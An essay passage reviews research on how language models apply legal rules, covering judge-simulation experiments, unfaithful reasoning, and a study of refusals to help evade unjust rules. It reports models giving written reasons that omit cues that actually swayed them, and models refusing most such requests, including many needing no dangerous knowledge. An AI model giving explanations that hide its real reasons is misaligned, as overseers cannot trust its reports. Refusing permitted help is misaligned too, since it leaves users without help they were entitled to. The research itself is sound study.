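Two studies gave language models cases that American federal judges had already decided in an experiment. The first, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a simulated war-crimes appeal that varied in whether the precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant was remorseful or defiant. GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations 25 times, using summaries of the longest documents.

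GPT-4o mostly followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, while the 31 judges gave little weight to the precedent and were harsher on the defiant defendant. The gap was widest when the precedent supported convicting the remorseful defendant. GPT-4o upheld that conviction every time, and the judges upheld it in about 40 per cent of cases.

Posner and Saran then told GPT-4o to reason as a legal realist, who would let moral and policy considerations affect the result. It still upheld the remorseful defendant's conviction every time, and used those considerations to explain why the precedent was right. A developer who only tells a model to favour liberty might similarly get judgments that discuss liberty more without protecting it better.

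Posner and Saran's later study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more ordinary dispute about a passenger injured in a car accident. The court had set her damages for pain and similar losses at $750,000. The question was whether to apply the law of Kansas, which capped such damages at $250,000, or that of Nebraska, which did not cap them. A court in Wyoming had to follow the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts instead look for whichever state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which Posner and Saran took to be the state where both parties lived.

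GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave the designers' answer in all 200 runs. The 61 judges gave it 52 per cent of the time. The judges applied the damages cap in 31 per cent of cases, although the designers' answer required it in 46 per cent, perhaps because they thought it unjust to leave a badly injured woman with a third of her damages. Two Llama 4 models also tended to avoid the cap. GPT-4.1 made a different mistake. It chose the state where the parties lived every time, even in Wyoming, where the rule plainly required otherwise.

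Posner and Saran are not sure that the judges were wrong in South Dakota. Under the test there, a court weighs several connections, and according to the official commentary a shared home state is only "likely" to be decisive. If their doubt is justified, GPT-5's perfect score looks less impressive, because in 100 South Dakota runs it never used a discretion that the law allowed. The magistrates who overlooked the word "may" also failed to use a discretion they had. The evidence comes from one dispute about money, but it tentatively suggests that a model like this is unlikely to invent an ambiguity to help somebody and might also miss a real one.

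### Reasons that leave out the cause

An agent's account of how it interpreted a rule is useful only if it is true. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the war-crimes conviction as a legal scholar instead of a judge, the defendant's character began to affect its answers. It agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was remorseful, the opposite of what the judges had done. Its written reasons never mentioned his character, and neither did the judges'.

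*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises similar results from other work. Turpin and colleagues found that models often used hidden cues to reach an answer without mentioning them in their step-by-step reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that more advanced reasoning models seldom disclosed hints that had clearly influenced them. In a small sample of reasoning records, Nunes and colleagues noticed that models tended to discuss a rule's wording even when somebody had broken only its purpose, and few mentioned the purpose. An auditor would therefore learn more by swapping the occupants in the housing files than by reading the agent's explanations.

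### Requests to get round an unjust rule

Many people will ask AI to help them avoid a rule they are subject to. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether models would help when the rule did not deserve obedience. They used Gemini 3 Pro to write 1,290 requests, including one from a journalist under authoritarian censorship. In most requests, the authority had no right to make the rule, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. The rest were controls, in which the rule was just and fairly applied. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, from governments to landlords, and automated checks removed cases where a reasonable person could defend a supposedly defective rule.

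The researchers sent the requests to 18 model versions from seven families. GPT-5.4 classified the responses without being told which model had written them. Across 19,430 responses about defective rules, the models refused in 75.4 per cent. They helped in the other 24.6 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent of the controls, so the defects made some difference. Many requests called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to defeat a security system, but the models still refused 59.6 per cent of the requests that did not.

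Models discussed whether the defect undermined the rule in 57.5 per cent of responses about defective rules, compared with 4.5 per cent of the controls. They did so in 56.5 per cent of refusals and, the figures imply, in about 61 per cent of responses that helped, so discussing the defect hardly predicted whether a model would help. In about 43 per cent of all responses about defective rules, the model considered the defect and still refused.

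A response counted as having considered the issue even if the model concluded that the rule was binding. Human reviewers also found that GPT-5.4 credited models with this kind of discussion too often.

How often the models helped varied a good deal. GPT-5.4 models helped with between 8 and 11 per cent of the defective rules. Grok 4 helped with 58 per cent of them, but also with a third of the just rules. Pattison and colleagues describe Grok 4 as more permissive rather than more discerning, though the gap between its two rates was slightly larger than average.

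I would not treat every refusal as a failure. A response counted as a refusal if it offered sympathy or a lawful alternative but no help with the evasion the user wanted. Komani's wife won her right to stay by going to court, and a model that sent her to a lawyer instead of explaining how to avoid the police would have counted as refusing. GPT-5.4 also classified about 70 per cent of the unhelpful responses as citing a harm other than the rule-breaking itself, although the researchers think that figure is too high.

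These results also do not show how a model would interpret a rule it had to apply, because the model only had to decide whether to help a user break one. Rikhoto needed an official who would read "continuously" correctly. A model that refused to tell a worker how to avoid a pass check might still, as the clerk with his file, find that he qualified to stay, and a model that helped him hide might read the Act against him. For the same reason, GPT-5's strictness in the accident case does not show whether it would help somebody evade an unjust law.

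### A direct test of a liberty presumption

None of these experiments told a model to prefer liberty when applying an unclear rule. To test that, researchers could give a model the housing agent's job under invented statutes, so it could not recall a real judgment. Each statute would have three versions: one that plainly allows the official to act against somebody, one that plainly forbids it, and one that independent lawyers agree could reasonably mean either. The researchers would tell the model to apply the presumption of liberty in some runs, to follow the statute's purpose in others, and give it neither instruction in the rest. They would count open refusals separately from interpretations.

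The presumption works if it produces more decisions for liberty under the unclear version of the statute and does not change decisions under the two clear versions. If it also changes decisions where the statute plainly allows the eviction, the model is overriding the statute in decisions presented as interpretation.

Half of the statutes should have an ordinary aim, such as emptying unsafe buildings, and half a racist one, but the disputed words should be identical in both. The model should state whether those words can have either meaning before it decides the case. If it calls them unclear only in the racist statutes, it may be inventing the doubt, as Judge Botha accused the majority of doing in *Toms*. The researchers should also check whether the model's reasons mention the presumption in the cases where adding the instruction changed the result.

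Lawyers and judges should decide the same case files under the same instructions as the model, because a model that sometimes departs from a rule's clear wording might still do so less often than they do.
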